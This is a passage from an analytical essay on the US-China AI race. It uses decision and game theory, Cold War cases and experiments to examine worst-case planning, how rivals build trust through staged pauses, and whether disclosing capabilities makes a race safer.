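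Rendall and colleagues object that the Trump administration wants AI dominance but has shown little concern about whether superintelligence would do what its makers intend. The plan also depends on the leader being willing to use up its lead, but a government that always assumes a hidden rival is close behind will never think it safe to stop for six months.

The threshold also depends on how officials rank the outcomes. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, whom Rendall and colleagues quote, compare the problem to the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red". They warn that officials who find falling behind unacceptable might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control. The shared danger would raise the threshold much less for such officials.

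### Rivals who react

The American estimators who thought it harmless to overestimate Soviet forces treated *C* as a small insurance premium. But insurance does not normally make a fire more likely, and almost none of them considered how Moscow might react. One reason, according to Garthoff, was that they saw Soviet aims as mainly offensive. An opponent bent on attack will arm whatever its target does.

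Counting the rival's reaction can change the decision. Suppose a complying rival has a 50 percent chance of answering a broken agreement with a full-speed programme, and the resulting race would do 60 units of harm. That raises *C* by 30, from 10 to 40. The threshold then rises from 10 to 31 percent when *L* is 90, and from 36 to 69 percent when *L* is 18.

Rendall and colleagues consider whether a state might go beyond racing and attack a rival's data centres to stop it from gaining a decisive advantage. They find it hard to imagine either the United States or China going to war with a nuclear-armed rival over research that looks harmless. But they think the risk would grow if one side could see that the other's AI was rapidly improving itself. Even a small chance of nuclear war would add a lot to *C*.

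A side's conduct can also change *p*. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue in *Against racing to AGI* (2025) that racing makes opponents more likely to race. Mateusz likewise argues that the commission that called for an AI Manhattan Project could have set off the race it claimed to be responding to. If an official used a fixed value of *p* to justify such a project, the project itself would make that value out of date.

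This objection fails if China would race anyway. Aschenbrenner expects Chinese leaders to see the military importance of AGI on their own as AI companies' revenues and valuations soar. The Cold War offers some support for this view, since Podvig attributes the Soviet missile buildup mainly to the inertia of the Soviet arms industry. Both camps tend to assume they know how strongly China would react to American moves, though this is one of the least certain factors.

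### Expected loss, regret and mere possibility

Officials rarely have a value of *p* that they trust, so they may prefer a rule that doesn't use one. One such rule is minimax regret, proposed by the statistician Leonard Savage, under which a side chooses the action whose largest possible regret is smallest. Regret is the difference between the result a side gets and the best it could have got had it known the truth. Here the largest regret is *L* from holding back and *C* from racing, so a side following the rule should race whenever *L* is greater than *C*.

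In this simple choice, minimax regret gives the same answer as assuming that *p* is 50 percent. That assumption may be sensible when a side knows nothing about its rival, but it is strange when inspectors have watched the rival comply for years.

Maximin, the formal name for strict worst-case planning, is harsher. *Decision Theory for Treatment Choice Problems with Partial Identification* (2023) adds to criticism of this rule that goes back to Savage in 1951. One weakness appears when holding back alone is only slightly worse than a joint race. Suppose *C* is 10 and *L* is 1. Maximin still recommends racing, to avoid that extra loss of 1. Minimax regret recommends holding back, and so does minimizing expected loss unless *p* is above 91 percent.

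The table applies the first two rules to the examples above. "Extra danger" means the added 15 from the risk of losing control, and "possible reaction" means the 50% chance that a complying rival starts to race.

| Assumptions | *C* | *L* | Lowest expected loss | Minimax regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rival's sprint would succeed | 10 | 90 | race if *p* is above 10% | race |
| Same, with extra danger | 25 | 75 | race if *p* is above 25% | race |
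| Same, with possible reaction only | 40 | 90 | race if *p* is above 31% | race |
| Sprint succeeds one time in five | 10 | 18 | race if *p* is above 36% | race |
| Same, with extra danger | 25 | 3 | race if *p* is above 89% | hold back |
| Same, with possible reaction only | 40 | 18 | race if *p* is above 69% | hold back |

A government that plans by possibility would race in every row. *Dueling Realisms*, a 1997 article by Brooks, identifies such planning as a central assumption of neorealism, the family of theories that includes Mearsheimer's. Neorealists argue that war can destroy a state, that intentions are uncertain and that only a state's own defences can protect it. Brooks replies that these are reasons for caution, but they don't force a rational state to ignore probabilities. When attack is unlikely and weapons are expensive, a state may sensibly accept some risk.

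Brooks mentions that Britain put its economy ahead of full military readiness in the mid-1930s. This is evidence that governments make such trade-offs, but not that they always make them well.

American intelligence agencies have also planned around what was possible rather than what was likely. Garthoff recounts that in December 1950 they warned against disregarding the possibility that the Soviet Union had already decided on general war, a claim that was almost impossible to refute. It took them until January 1952 to judge, cautiously, that a deliberate Soviet attack that year was unlikely. Their worst-case estimates of Soviet military strength were usually for a date one and a half to two years ahead, and they kept postponing that date.

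Acting on a mere possibility means setting the formula's threshold at zero, which is right only if *C* is zero or *L* is infinite. If permanent defeat counts as an infinite loss, human extinction presumably does too. Then, if racing adds any chance of extinction, *C* is also infinite and the formula gives no answer.

Mearsheimer himself did not plan for the worst over Iraq. In *Conversations in International Relations*, his interviewers suggested that, by his own logic, uncertainty about Iraq's future intentions justified a preventive war. He answered that he had compared costs and benefits. He preferred living with Iraqi nuclear weapons because he expected an invasion to be a disaster.

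### When the worst case should decide

Planning for the worst is rational for someone who believes that a lead of months would be decisive, that a rival could probably gain one before anyone noticed, that racing would greatly improve the chance of stopping the rival without adding much danger, and that the rival's choice would not depend on theirs. Under these beliefs, the threshold is 10 percent or lower, and public evidence about secret AI programmes is not good enough to show that *p* is below that.

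The scientists who feared a German atomic bomb in 1942 were in roughly this position. Their countries were already at war with Germany, so they had no agreement to lose and little reason to worry about provoking the Germans. *C* was mostly the cost of the project, and *L* was enormous.

These beliefs are harder to hold together in the case of superintelligence. An AI that could disarm a nuclear power within months would probably also be very hard to control, so anything that raises *L* tends to raise *C* as well. Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman, whose work Mateusz summarises, argue that the assumptions that make racing attractive also imply the risks of war and loss of control.

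The argument is also stronger for China than for the United States. Because American companies train their largest models with far more compute than Chinese companies do, a secret sprint is more likely to succeed if the United States attempts it. A Chinese official worried about a hidden American programme therefore has a larger *L*, and so a lower threshold for racing, than an American official worried about a Chinese one. American planners who consider only their own worst case may miss how strong the argument for racing looks to Chinese officials.

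### Hedges short of defection

A side can also prepare for cheating while it keeps the agreement. Suppose *p* is 12 percent, *C* is 10 and *L* is 90. The expected loss is 10.8 from holding back and 8.8 from racing, so racing is better. But if the side could spend 2 on precautions that halved *L* to 45, the expected loss from holding back would fall to 2 + 0.12 × 45, or 7.4. Holding back would then be better, even with *p* unchanged.

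Several precautions could reduce *L*. A government could make its laboratories harder to steal from, as Aschenbrenner recommends, and strengthen its computer networks and nuclear command systems against attack. It could keep chips and trained staff ready to restart development quickly. Better monitoring would reduce the time a rival could race ahead undetected. Even Graylin, who wants narrower export controls, accepts that some controls could gain time in a direct conflict.

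Ben-Gad, Ben-Haim and Peled (2019) study how to divide a defence budget without reliable odds of war. They usually prefer a plan that gives acceptable results across a wide range of errors to one that does best on a single estimate. They find that this shifts spending from some kinds of defence to others. In AI, the same reasoning would favour precautions that are useful whether *p* is 2 percent or 20 percent.

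Some hedges alarm the rival. A reserve of idle chips and trained staff, for example, looks much like preparation for a secret sprint. If such a reserve raised *p* from 12 to 20 percent in the example above, the expected loss from holding back with the hedge would be 11, slightly more than from holding back without it at the original 12 percent. Eric Drexler, an AI researcher, warns in AI Prospects' *Don’t Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race* that one side's reasonable hedge can look to others like aggression.

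Drexler suggests that rivals start by working together on verification methods, safety standards and defensive uses of AI. They could do this without giving up their current positions, and move from competition to cooperation later. He calls these steps "zero-regret options", which goes a little too far, since research on defending computer networks can also reveal ways to attack them. The steps are still less provocative than a stockpile of chips, and some might reassure a rival if a side that planned to cheat would lose too much by taking them. Tighter security at a country's own laboratories is probably the safest first step, because it protects the country's lead without giving it any new means of attack.

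## How much trust restraint needs, and how rivals can build it

Hedges limit the damage if a rival cheats. A side can also try to find out whether the rival wants to cheat, and to show the rival that it has no wish to cheat. In Andrew Kydd's model of this process, a sincere rival likes joint restraint best, but an exploiter would rather race while the other side holds back.

### The trust threshold

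Let *t* be trust, the probability that the rival is sincere, and suppose that a sincere rival will hold back and an exploiter will race. With the payoffs of the assurance game, holding back brings 2*t* − (1 − *t*) on average and racing brings *t*. Holding back is at least as good when:

2*t* − (1 − *t*) ≥ *t*

This simplifies to *t* ≥ ½, which matches the 50 percent threshold for racing in the same game.

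The more harm an exploiter can do, the more trust a side needs to hold back. If a side that holds back alone loses *x* instead of 1, it needs *t* ≥ *x* / (1 + *x*), or 75 percent when *x* is 3. A larger reward for racing alone also raises the threshold. If the loss stays at 1 but the reward rises from 1 to 1.5, the threshold rises from 50 to 67 percent.

Both sides' trust has to pass the threshold, because a side that knows its rival distrusts it will expect the rival to race. If A is 95 percent sure of B but B is only 40 percent sure of A, A needs to change what B believes about A, and better intelligence about B would not help with that.

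A side needs less trust if it can move first and be sure that its rival will see what it did. A sincere rival then answers restraint with restraint and racing with racing, so a side can no longer gain 1 by racing against a restrained rival, and racing yields 0 whether or not the rival is sincere. Holding back is worthwhile if 2*t* − (1 − *t*) is at least 0, which requires trust of only one third. A risk that the rival will misread the move raises the threshold again.

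Trusting a rival's aims may still not be enough to prevent a race. *The Calculus of the Security Dilemma* (Acharya and Ramsay, 2013) models two countries that are slightly unsure whether military technology favours attack, and therefore whether they are in an assurance game or a prisoner's dilemma. Each gets its own slightly inaccurate reading of the technology. A country whose reading clearly favours attack will race. A country whose reading favours attack somewhat less worries that its rival got a worse reading and will race, so it races too. The same worry spreads to countries with more reassuring readings, until no reading is reassuring enough for a country to hold back. In the paper's main examples, this happens whenever a country must be more than 50 percent sure that its rival will hold back before doing so itself, however small the inaccuracy in the readings.

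Few officials reason through endless layers of beliefs about each other's beliefs, and Acharya and Ramsay present the layers as a metaphor for leaders' deep suspicions. Their result suggests that two governments could each be convinced of the other's good intentions and still race, because neither is sure how the other sees the situation.

### Why a buildup can rationally cause fear

In *Game Theory and the Spiral Model* (1997), Kydd showed that a weapons buildup can increase fear even if everyone reasons perfectly, without the psychological biases people often blame for arms races, such as seeing one's own weapons as defensive and a rival's as hostile. Each state in the model is either greedy or interested only in its own security. Before deciding whether to build more weapons, it receives imperfect intelligence about its rival, which leaves it either trusting or fearful, and it doesn't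 know what intelligence the rival has received. In one of the model's equilibria (outcomes in which neither state could do better by changing only its own behaviour), the only states that refrain from building are those that want security and trust their rival.

Suppose A thinks there is a 30 percent chance that B is greedy, a 20 percent chance that B wants only security but is afraid of A, and a 50 percent chance that B wants only security and trusts A. If B starts building, A can rule out the last possibility. Greed accounts for 30 of the remaining 50 percentage points, so A should now think it 60 percent likely that B is greedy. A's estimate has doubled through sound reasoning, even though B may only be afraid. If B had not built, A would have known that B wanted only security.

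Similarly, if China suddenly built many data centres, American analysts might conclude that Beijing was not relaxed about American AI, without being able to tell whether it was ambitious or afraid.

Kydd still expects tragic conflicts, those between two states that both want only security, to be a small share of conflicts, especially as information improves. Two such states fight only if at least one of them is misinformed, while a greedy state causes conflict whatever anyone believes.

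That share depends on how good the information is. Suppose 80 percent of states are sincere and intelligence about them is right 90 percent of the time. A sincere state that gets an alarming report should race, because its trust in the other state falls to 31 percent. Both states are sincere in 64 percent of pairs, and in 19 percent of those at least one gets a false alarming report, so about 12 percent of all pairs end in tragic conflict. Another 36 percent include a greedy state, which makes tragic conflicts a quarter of all conflicts. If intelligence were right 99 percent of the time, they would be about 3 percent.

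Kydd's optimism may not apply to AI, because evidence about whether a government is secretly racing is surely less than 99 percent reliable. Acemoglu and Wolitzky also dispute that optimism for rivals that meet repeatedly, since even rare misreadings can then cause a lot of conflict between sincere sides.

### Kydd's two-round game

A side that says it is sincere does little to reassure its rival, because an exploiter would say so too. In 1907 the German kaiser told a British newspaper that his navy was meant for use against Japan, but according to *Game Theory and the Spiral Model*, the interview only made relations with Britain worse.

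A convincing signal has to be something an exploiter would not want to copy. Kydd (2000), in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, found that sincere players can reassure each other if they are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for the sake of cooperation. They probably are, because both kinds of player suffer if a rival takes advantage of their restraint, but an exploiter that holds back also gives up its own chance to take advantage.

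In Kydd's game, as Yoder and Haynes set it out, both sides choose at the same time whether to hold back or race. Each then sees what the other did, revises its trust and chooses again. The first-round payoffs are the second-round payoffs multiplied by a number α, so if α is 0.2, the first round matters a fifth as much as the second.

Suppose each side starts with trust of one third, which is too low for restraint in a single round. Suppose also that sincere sides hold back in the first round, exploiters race, and from then on everyone treats a side that held back as sincere. The table shows what each kind of player could expect over both rounds.

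| First-round stakes (α) | Sincere side holds back | Sincere side races | Exploiter holds back | Exploiter races |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.67 | 0.13 | 0.53 | 0.27 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 0.67 | 1.00 | −0.33 | 2.00 |

When α is 1, a sincere side does better by holding back and an exploiter does better by racing. Each side's first-round choice therefore reveals its type, and two sincere sides can safely hold back in the second round. Game theorists call this a separating equilibrium.

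When α is 3, the first round matters so much that even a sincere side prefers to race. Both kinds of side race in both rounds, so nobody can tell them apart. This is called a pooling equilibrium.

When α is 0.4, an exploiter does better by pretending to be sincere, because it gives up only a little in the first round for a chance to cheat in the second, when more is at stake. But if all exploiters pretended, sincere sides would learn nothing from seeing restraint. They would still be too distrustful to hold back in the second round, so exploiters would gain nothing by pretending. In the resulting mixed equilibrium, exploiters hold back some of the time, and sincere sides that see restraint hold back in return only some of the time.

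If trust is above one half and the first-round stakes are low, there is also a more cooperative kind of pooling, in which everyone holds back in the first round. Sincere sides hold back again in the second round because they trusted their rivals enough from the start, and exploiters then cheat them.

### Why the first step must be the right size

The limits on α follow from what each kind of player gives up. An exploiter loses α by holding back in the first round, whatever its rival does. In return, it gets a chance to exploit a sincere rival later, which is worth 2*t*. It will refuse to pretend to be sincere only if α is at least 2*t*.

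A sincere side that holds back gains α if its rival is sincere and loses α if its rival is an exploiter. When trust is below one half, its average loss is α(1 − 2*t*). It also expects to gain 2*t* from joint restraint in the second round, so it will take the risk if α(1 − 2*t*) is no more than 2*t*. Putting the two conditions together, the first round separates the two kinds when:

2*t* ≤ α ≤ 2*t* / (1 − 2*t*)

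Lower trust calls for a smaller first step. With trust of one third, α can be anywhere from 0.67 to 2. With trust of 20 percent, it must be between 0.40 and 0.67, and with trust of 10 percent, between 0.20 and 0.25.

Some range always exists, which is why Kydd concluded that sincere states can reassure each other "no matter how mistrustful they are to begin with". But the range becomes very narrow when trust is low, which is when rivals most need it. At 10 percent trust, they would have to judge the importance of a first step to within about a quarter of its value, while disagreeing about almost everything else. Offensive realists call this a "Goldilocks problem" and doubt that real states can solve it.

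The game also has an equilibrium in which everyone races in both rounds, whatever the stakes or level of trust. Kydd sets it aside because sufficiently trusting players who could do better by cooperating would be unlikely to settle on it. His reasoning is less convincing for two governments that are already racing and expect to continue.

### Gorbachev's concessions

Kydd used the theory to explain how Mikhail Gorbachev, who became the Soviet leader in 1985, reassured the United States. *The End of the Cold War* traces the main steps, which began with arms control measures that Moscow took on its own and later included its withdrawal from Afghanistan and large cuts to its conventional forces in Europe. In December 1987, the two countries signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which eliminated a whole class of missiles. A year later, Gorbachev announced that the Soviet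 army would shrink by half a million troops.

The sequence fits the model fairly well. The INF Treaty was a substantial step, but it left the Soviet Union with long-range nuclear missiles that could deter an attack even if the Americans cheated. The troop cuts would have hurt a government that hoped to conquer or intimidate Western Europe much more than one that wanted only to be safe. A Soviet leader with expansionist aims could have made friendly speeches, but would have had good reason to keep the troops.

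Still, these concessions were not the only reason trust grew. Gorbachev had also released the dissident physicist Andrei Sakharov from internal exile in 1986 and relaxed censorship, and some American officials were already revising their opinion of Moscow before the INF Treaty. It is therefore hard to say how much of the later trust came from the arms cuts.

The Soviet economy was also weak. In Kydd's 1997 model, states that are weak or find arms races expensive are especially likely to show their good intentions by not building. But a sceptic could reply that an expansionist government short of money would have made some of the same cuts and waited for the economy to recover. Similarly, China's relatively small training runs may reflect a shortage of chips rather than restraint.

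Forsberg argues in *Power, interests and trust* (1999) that the end of the Cold War can be told as a story of growing trust. Historians still disagree about whether leaders on either side were ever confident of the other's intentions. The leaders may instead have cooperated because the risks had become tolerable.

### A laboratory test

Yoder and Haynes tested Kydd's game on 321 people, nearly all of them undergraduates, in 18 sessions at Purdue University. In each session, subjects played between 24 and 43 games. For each game, a computer paired them at random and made each one either sincere or an exploiter. Players knew their own kind but were told only the chance that their partner was sincere, which was one third, one half or two thirds. Yoder and Haynes also varied α from 0.2 to 2.

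In the second round, two sincere players who both cooperated earned $1 each. A sincere player who defected against a cooperator earned 67 cents. For an exploiter, these two amounts were reversed. Players of either kind earned 33 cents if both defected, and nothing if they cooperated while their partner defected. Between the rounds, each player guessed their partner's kind, earning 50 cents for a correct answer, and said how confident they were in the guess.

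The signals worked in the direction Kydd predicted. Sincere players made up less than 60 percent of first-round cooperators when α was 0.2 and nearly 85 percent when α was 2. Players also became more trusting after seeing a partner cooperate at higher stakes. Second-round cooperation between sincere players was most common at intermediate stakes, where signals were fairly believable and fairly frequent.

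But cooperation was much rarer than predicted. The model predicted that sincere pairs would always cooperate in the second round in 14 of the 18 combinations of trust and stakes. Averaged over the three levels of trust, their actual rate never rose much above 40 percent. With high initial trust, it peaked at 54 percent. With low initial trust, sincere pairs failed to cooperate 60 to 80 percent of the time even at intermediate stakes. Initial distrust made a large difference, although Kydd had argued that sincere players could overcome any amount of it.

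Many players were too pessimistic. When a sincere player should have cooperated in the first round, given how others were actually playing, 43 percent defected. This cost them money. With high trust and α at 0.6, cooperating earned an average of 91 cents, compared with 65 cents for defecting. Defectors guessed their partner's kind correctly 65 percent of the time, compared with 79 percent for cooperators. Players did not noticeably change their behaviour with practice, so inexperience probably doesn't explain the result.

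Yoder and Haynes conclude that worst-case thinking is a habit some people have, not something uncertainty forces on everyone. Others who know about the habit have to allow for it. If only 57 percent of sincere rivals hold back, a side playing a single round would need to be about 88 percent sure that its rival is sincere, instead of 50 percent, before holding back itself.

Undergraduates playing for a dollar are a weak guide to what governments would do. Officials might be more cooperative because they have more experience and can take advice, talk to their rivals and spend months on a decision, or less cooperative because they face much greater losses if they are wrong. The experiment suggests that reassurance is harder than the theory implies, but it is weaker evidence of how often reassurance would fail in practice.

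### First steps in AI

Many of the friendly gestures that AI rivals have made so far would require little sacrifice from a government planning to exploit its rival's restraint. A government that secretly hoped to build superintelligence first could still set up a channel for AI incidents or agree that humans should be involved in military decisions. These measures may prevent accidents, but they are poor evidence of a government's aims.

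A better first step would restrict what an exploiter most wants to do. Suppose the United States and China are considering a 12-month pause on training runs above a certain amount of compute, and each thinks there is a 20 percent chance that the other is sincere. They could begin with a shorter pause on the same runs. If the stakes are proportional to the length of the pause, α is the length of the first pause in months divided by 12. The range for 20 percent trust, 0.40 to 0.67, gives a first pause of about five to eight months.

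A first pause of one month would be too short. An exploiter would give up 0.08 by observing it and expect to gain 0.40 by cheating during the longer pause that follows, so it would pretend to be sincere. Ten months would be too long, because a sincere government would expect to lose 0.50 in the first pause and gain only 0.40 from the longer one. With a first pause of six months, an exploiter would have to give up 0.50 for an expected gain of 0.40, so it would refuse or break the pause. A sincere government would comply, because it would expect to lose only 0.30 for the same expected gain.

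If trust were only 10 percent, the first pause would have to last between 2.4 and 3 months. Hedges such as better security and defences would make it easier to choose a suitable length. If they halved the loss a side suffers if it holds back alone, the range would widen to between 4.4 and 6.9 months.

These figures are only illustrative, because nobody can measure trust so precisely. If AI progress is speeding up, a month at the end of a pause may matter more than a month at the beginning. The most important assumption is that each side will know, by the end of the first pause, whether the other kept to it. An exploiter that could train in secret would gain the other side's trust without giving anything up.

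*Costly Adjustments, Markets and International Reassurance* considers how markets could help leaders reassure their rivals. When a leader announces that they will cooperate, businesses make expensive changes to prepare. A leader who planned to cheat would not want businesses to bear that expense for nothing, so the announcement itself can be believable.

In AI, a credible promise to pause might lead investors to cancel data centres and companies to move researchers to other work, which would damage the chances of a government that secretly planned to sprint. This would happen only if businesses believed the promise and the government depended on them. The promise would be less convincing if the state could build its own secret facilities, or if companies kept building because they needed the chips to serve customers.

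### When aims change

A side that is sincere today may not be sincere in five years. In Kydd's game, players keep the same preferences in both rounds, and Acemoglu and Wolitzky assume the same of rivals that meet many times. But real governments and companies get new leaders, and existing leaders change their minds. This worry underlies Mearsheimer's argument for constant fear.

Even complete trust would fade if a rival's aims could change unnoticed. Suppose a sincere rival has a 10 percent chance each year of permanently becoming an exploiter. Without new evidence, trust would fall from 100 percent to 53 percent after six years and 48 percent after seven, which is below the basic threshold. If the loss from exploitation were 3 instead of 1, the threshold would be 75 percent, and trust would fall below it in the third year.

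After Gorbachev lost power in 1991, what Americans had learned about his aims was much less useful for judging those of his successors. In 2019 the United States left the INF Treaty after accusing Russia of violating it. AI companies can change faster. Anthropic's promise to pause if it lacked adequate safeguards lasted less than three years.

Rivals can partly deal with this by repeating costly signals, so that each side regularly gets new evidence. They can also choose steps that would limit a future exploiter. Once the Soviet Union had destroyed its intermediate-range missiles, a more aggressive successor would have needed time and money to replace them. A pause in AI training offers less protection, because the chips and the researchers' knowledge remain, and a new leader could restart work within days.

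The objection is weaker for short agreements. If an agreement is meant to gain a year or two for safety research, as Amodei suggests, a rival's aims need to stay the same only for that long. With a 10 percent chance of change each year, a rival known to be sincere at the start would still have an 81 percent chance of being sincere after two years. That is enough trust for restraint unless the loss from being exploited is more than about four times as large as in the basic game.

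## Whether knowing a rival's position makes a race safer

A side that is sure of its rival's aims may still not know how close the rival is to a breakthrough. Sharing that information can make a race to build a dangerous new technology riskier, because two rivals who learn that they are nearly level may take less care than they did when each was guessing. In most models of ordinary arms races, where each side buys more of a known weapon, better information about the rival reduces risk.

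### A race in which safety costs speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, *c*, and chooses a safety level, *s*, between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

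A safe win is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A team whose rival wins safely gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is its enmity towards the rival. At enmity 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at enmity 1 it considers a rival's safe win as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams know each other's capability. The leader wants as much safety as possible without giving its rival a reason to overtake. If the leader chooses safety level *s* and the rival is behind by Δ, the rival can win only by cutting its own safety to just below *s* − Δ. Winning that way is worth about *s* − Δ to the rival, and losing is worth (1 − *e*)*s*, where *e* is the enmity between the teams. The rival will accept defeat as long as *s* − Δ ≤ (1 − *e*)*s*, which simplifies to *s* ≤ Δ/*e*. The leader therefore chooses the smaller of 1 and Δ/*e*.

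With enmity of 0.9, a lead of 0.3 gives safety of one third, so the chance of disaster is two in three, while a lead of 0.9 gives full safety. If full precautions would delay a project by ten months, these leads would be three and nine months. Published estimates of the American lead in AI cover about that range and more, so an official who applied this formula could put the chance of disaster anywhere from almost 100% to zero.

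### What each side knows

Armstrong and colleagues compared this case with two others, one in which each team knows only its own capability and one in which no team knows even that. In all three, everyone knows that capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and a maximum, µ. A larger µ means that skill matters more and cutting corners matters less. Their formulas give these chances of disaster for two teams with enmity of 0.9:

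| µ | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows its own | Each knows both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 44% | 65% | 63% |
| 1.44 | 20% | 49% | 49% |
| 2 | 0% | 30% | 38% |
| 3 | 0% | 13% | 27% |

Complete ignorance is always safest here, because a team that doesn't know whether it is ahead cannot tell whether cutting corners would win the race or just spoil a victory it would have had anyway. In 2013 Armstrong and colleagues thought AI research was close to this state, because nobody knew how hard AI was to build or which route would work. Companies that sell leading models now know far more about their own abilities, so the practical choice is between the other two cases.

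When each team knows only its own capability, weak teams take risks and strong teams can be careful, so a reckless winner is likely only if both teams are weak. When capabilities are public, a close race is enough to make even two strong teams reckless. As µ rises, two weak teams become much rarer than two closely matched ones, so public information is more dangerous than private information in the lower rows of the table.

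More competitors also make a close race more likely. When µ is 1.44 and capabilities are public, going from two teams to five raises the chance of disaster from 49 to 73 percent.

### How much a small lead matters

In this model, a team with a slightly higher score always wins, but real research involves luck. *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) therefore adds decisiveness, *m*, which measures how strongly a lead in performance raises the chance of winning. A team whose score is higher by *d* wins with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−*md*)). If *m* is 0, both teams are equally likely to win. A team with a lead of 0.1 wins 65 percent of the time when *m* is 6 and 88 percent of the time when *m* is 20.

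Decisiveness determines what a side gains by cutting corners. Two sides that know they are exactly level will each choose safety of 2/(*me*), or full safety if that figure is above 1. Solving the same equations for other gaps, again with enmity of 0.9 and both sides knowing the gap, gives these chances of disaster:

| Lead in capability | *m* = 2 | *m* = 6 | Fully decisive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 63% | 100% |
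| 0.3 | 3% | 56% | 67% |
| 0.9 | 6% | 17% | 0% |

When *m* is 2, cutting corners helps so little that even evenly matched rivals take full precautions. The remaining danger comes from a rival that is behind, takes less care and gets lucky. In a fully decisive race, the danger depends entirely on the gap between the rivals.

Disclosure therefore calms rivals who discover they are far apart but alarms those who discover they are close. Emery-Xu and colleagues simulated both effects over the whole range of capabilities, with µ at 1.44 and enmity at 0.9. Public information was safer than private information when *m* was below about 6 and riskier above that.

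But high decisiveness does not always make disclosure harmful. At the simulated values, the two kinds of information are equally dangerous in a fully decisive race, at 49 percent. If µ is 1 instead, public information is slightly safer even in a fully decisive race. A policymaker would need to know µ and the level of enmity as well as *m*, and nobody has measured any of them for AI.

Emery-Xu and colleagues expect decisiveness to be low early in a field's history, when nobody knows what extra effort will achieve, and high when developers are improving something that already works. They illustrate this with the atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet scientists were still publishing important results on nuclear fission. By 1942 the range had narrowed enough for the Americans to forecast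 when they would finish, and they spent far more. They later carried out the first test even though some physicists, including Edward Teller, still worried that it might ignite the atmosphere.

The example only partly fits the theory. The war could also explain the secrecy and the spending. Emery-Xu and colleagues themselves mention that the project kept taking unnecessary risks after it was clear that Germany would lose, which a race against Germany can't explain.

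In 2023 Emery-Xu and colleagues could cite experts who thought transformative AI was decades away. They warned that hype about rapid progress might make the race more dangerous. The case that decisiveness is low is weaker now that AI increasingly helps build its successors, because a small lead may grow. If decisiveness is rising, rivals who want to compare capabilities would do better to start early, before news of a close race becomes more alarming.

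### Uncertainty and error

These comparisons assume that a side that doesn't know its rival's capability still estimates the odds correctly. But a side that has been misled may be confident about a gap that doesn't exist, as the US Air Force was in 1960.

In a fully decisive race with enmity of 0.9, a leader that knows its true lead is 0.9 takes full precautions. If it overestimates its rival and thinks its lead is only 0.3, it cuts its safety to one third of that level. It still wins, because the rival is too far back to catch up, but its mistake alone raises the chance of disaster from zero to 67 percent.

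If the leader wrongly thinks it is 0.3 behind, the result is worse. The side that is behind in such a race chooses only 1 − *e* times the safety level of the side ahead, or about 3 percent in this case. The leader would therefore abandon nearly all its precautions to catch up with a rival that is actually behind it.

Underestimating a rival also hurts the leader. Suppose the true lead is 0.3, but the leader thinks it is 0.9 and takes full precautions. A rival that notices the mistake can win with safety of just under 0.7. Compared with a race in which the leader knows the true lead, the leader's payoff falls from 0.33 to about 0.07. But the chance of disaster also falls, from 67 percent to about 30 percent, because the rival is more careful than the leader would have been.

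In these examples, the leader loses 0.67 by overestimating its rival and only 0.26 by underestimating it. An official who cares mainly about staying ahead might still prefer to overestimate, because the leader then keeps its lead.

Correcting the first two errors would make everyone safer, but correcting the third would help the leader while making a disaster more likely. Learning about a government's capabilities could relieve or frighten a rival, depending on what the rival already believes. A government therefore needs some idea of those beliefs when deciding whether to reveal its capabilities.

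### Four historical cases

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate their results with four cases, which they sort by the size of the gap and by whether it was public.

| | Small gap | Large gap |
|---|---|---|
| **Capabilities private** | South Africa's nuclear weapons: low risk | US-Soviet missile race: high risk |
| **Capabilities public** | Space race: high risk | Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty: low risk |

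They argue that the United States rushed to build missiles in the 1950s because it thought it was behind, and that the Soviet Union might have prevented the race by credibly revealing its true capabilities. But the United States was wrong to think it was behind, and their model leaves out mistaken beliefs. The American buildup also continued after better information arrived in 1961, and Khrushchev, who was bluffing, had no reason to reveal the truth.

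The space race is a better example of disclosure speeding up a close race. Eisenhower had given the American satellite programme low priority. After Sputnik he made it urgent, and the first American satellite reached orbit four months later. This is evidence that rivals hurry when they learn they are close, but it provides little evidence about shared disasters, because a failed satellite launch endangers few people.

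South Africa secretly finished its first nuclear weapon in 1979 and five more by 1990, and no rival raced to match it. Calling this a small gap is odd, though, because the United States and the Soviet Union had thousands of such weapons. On the Non-Proliferation Treaty, Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that countries such as Argentina and Brazil held back partly because everyone could see how far behind they were. But the treaty also offered them peaceful nuclear technology and exposed cheats to retaliation. It may have worked for those reasons, and their model doesn't include agreements.

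### How people behave when they can see the gap

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) tests some of the behaviour these models assume. Pairs of people played a race of at least five rounds. In each round, a player could develop safely and move one step, or develop unsafely, move one and a half steps and earn a higher immediate payoff. Unsafe choices increased a player's own risk of a setback if they won or tied, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent.

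Fernández Domingos and Han had planned to test whether people took more care when the maximum risk was 90 percent rather than 60 percent, and found no significant difference. People's general willingness to take risks didn't predict their choices either. The researchers then looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions by 338 players. The clearest was that an unsafe choice by the opponent raised the odds of an unsafe choice by the player in the next round, by roughly 80 to 90 percent in the fullest analyses.

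Players who were behind also tended to choose the unsafe option more often than players who were ahead, as the race models predict, but the evidence for this is weaker. When both players had just chosen the safe option, each extra step of lead cut the odds of an unsafe choice by about a quarter. This effect was barely significant and depended on how the analysis treated first-round choices. A lead had no such effect on players who had just chosen the unsafe option.

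The experiment did not compare players who knew the gap with players who didn't, so it doesn't show whether disclosure helps. Each setback also hurt only the player who had it, whereas an AI disaster might hurt both sides. The copying still matters for a restraint agreement, because it suggests that if one side visibly cuts corners, the other may follow even when it is not losing.

### When rivals can respond

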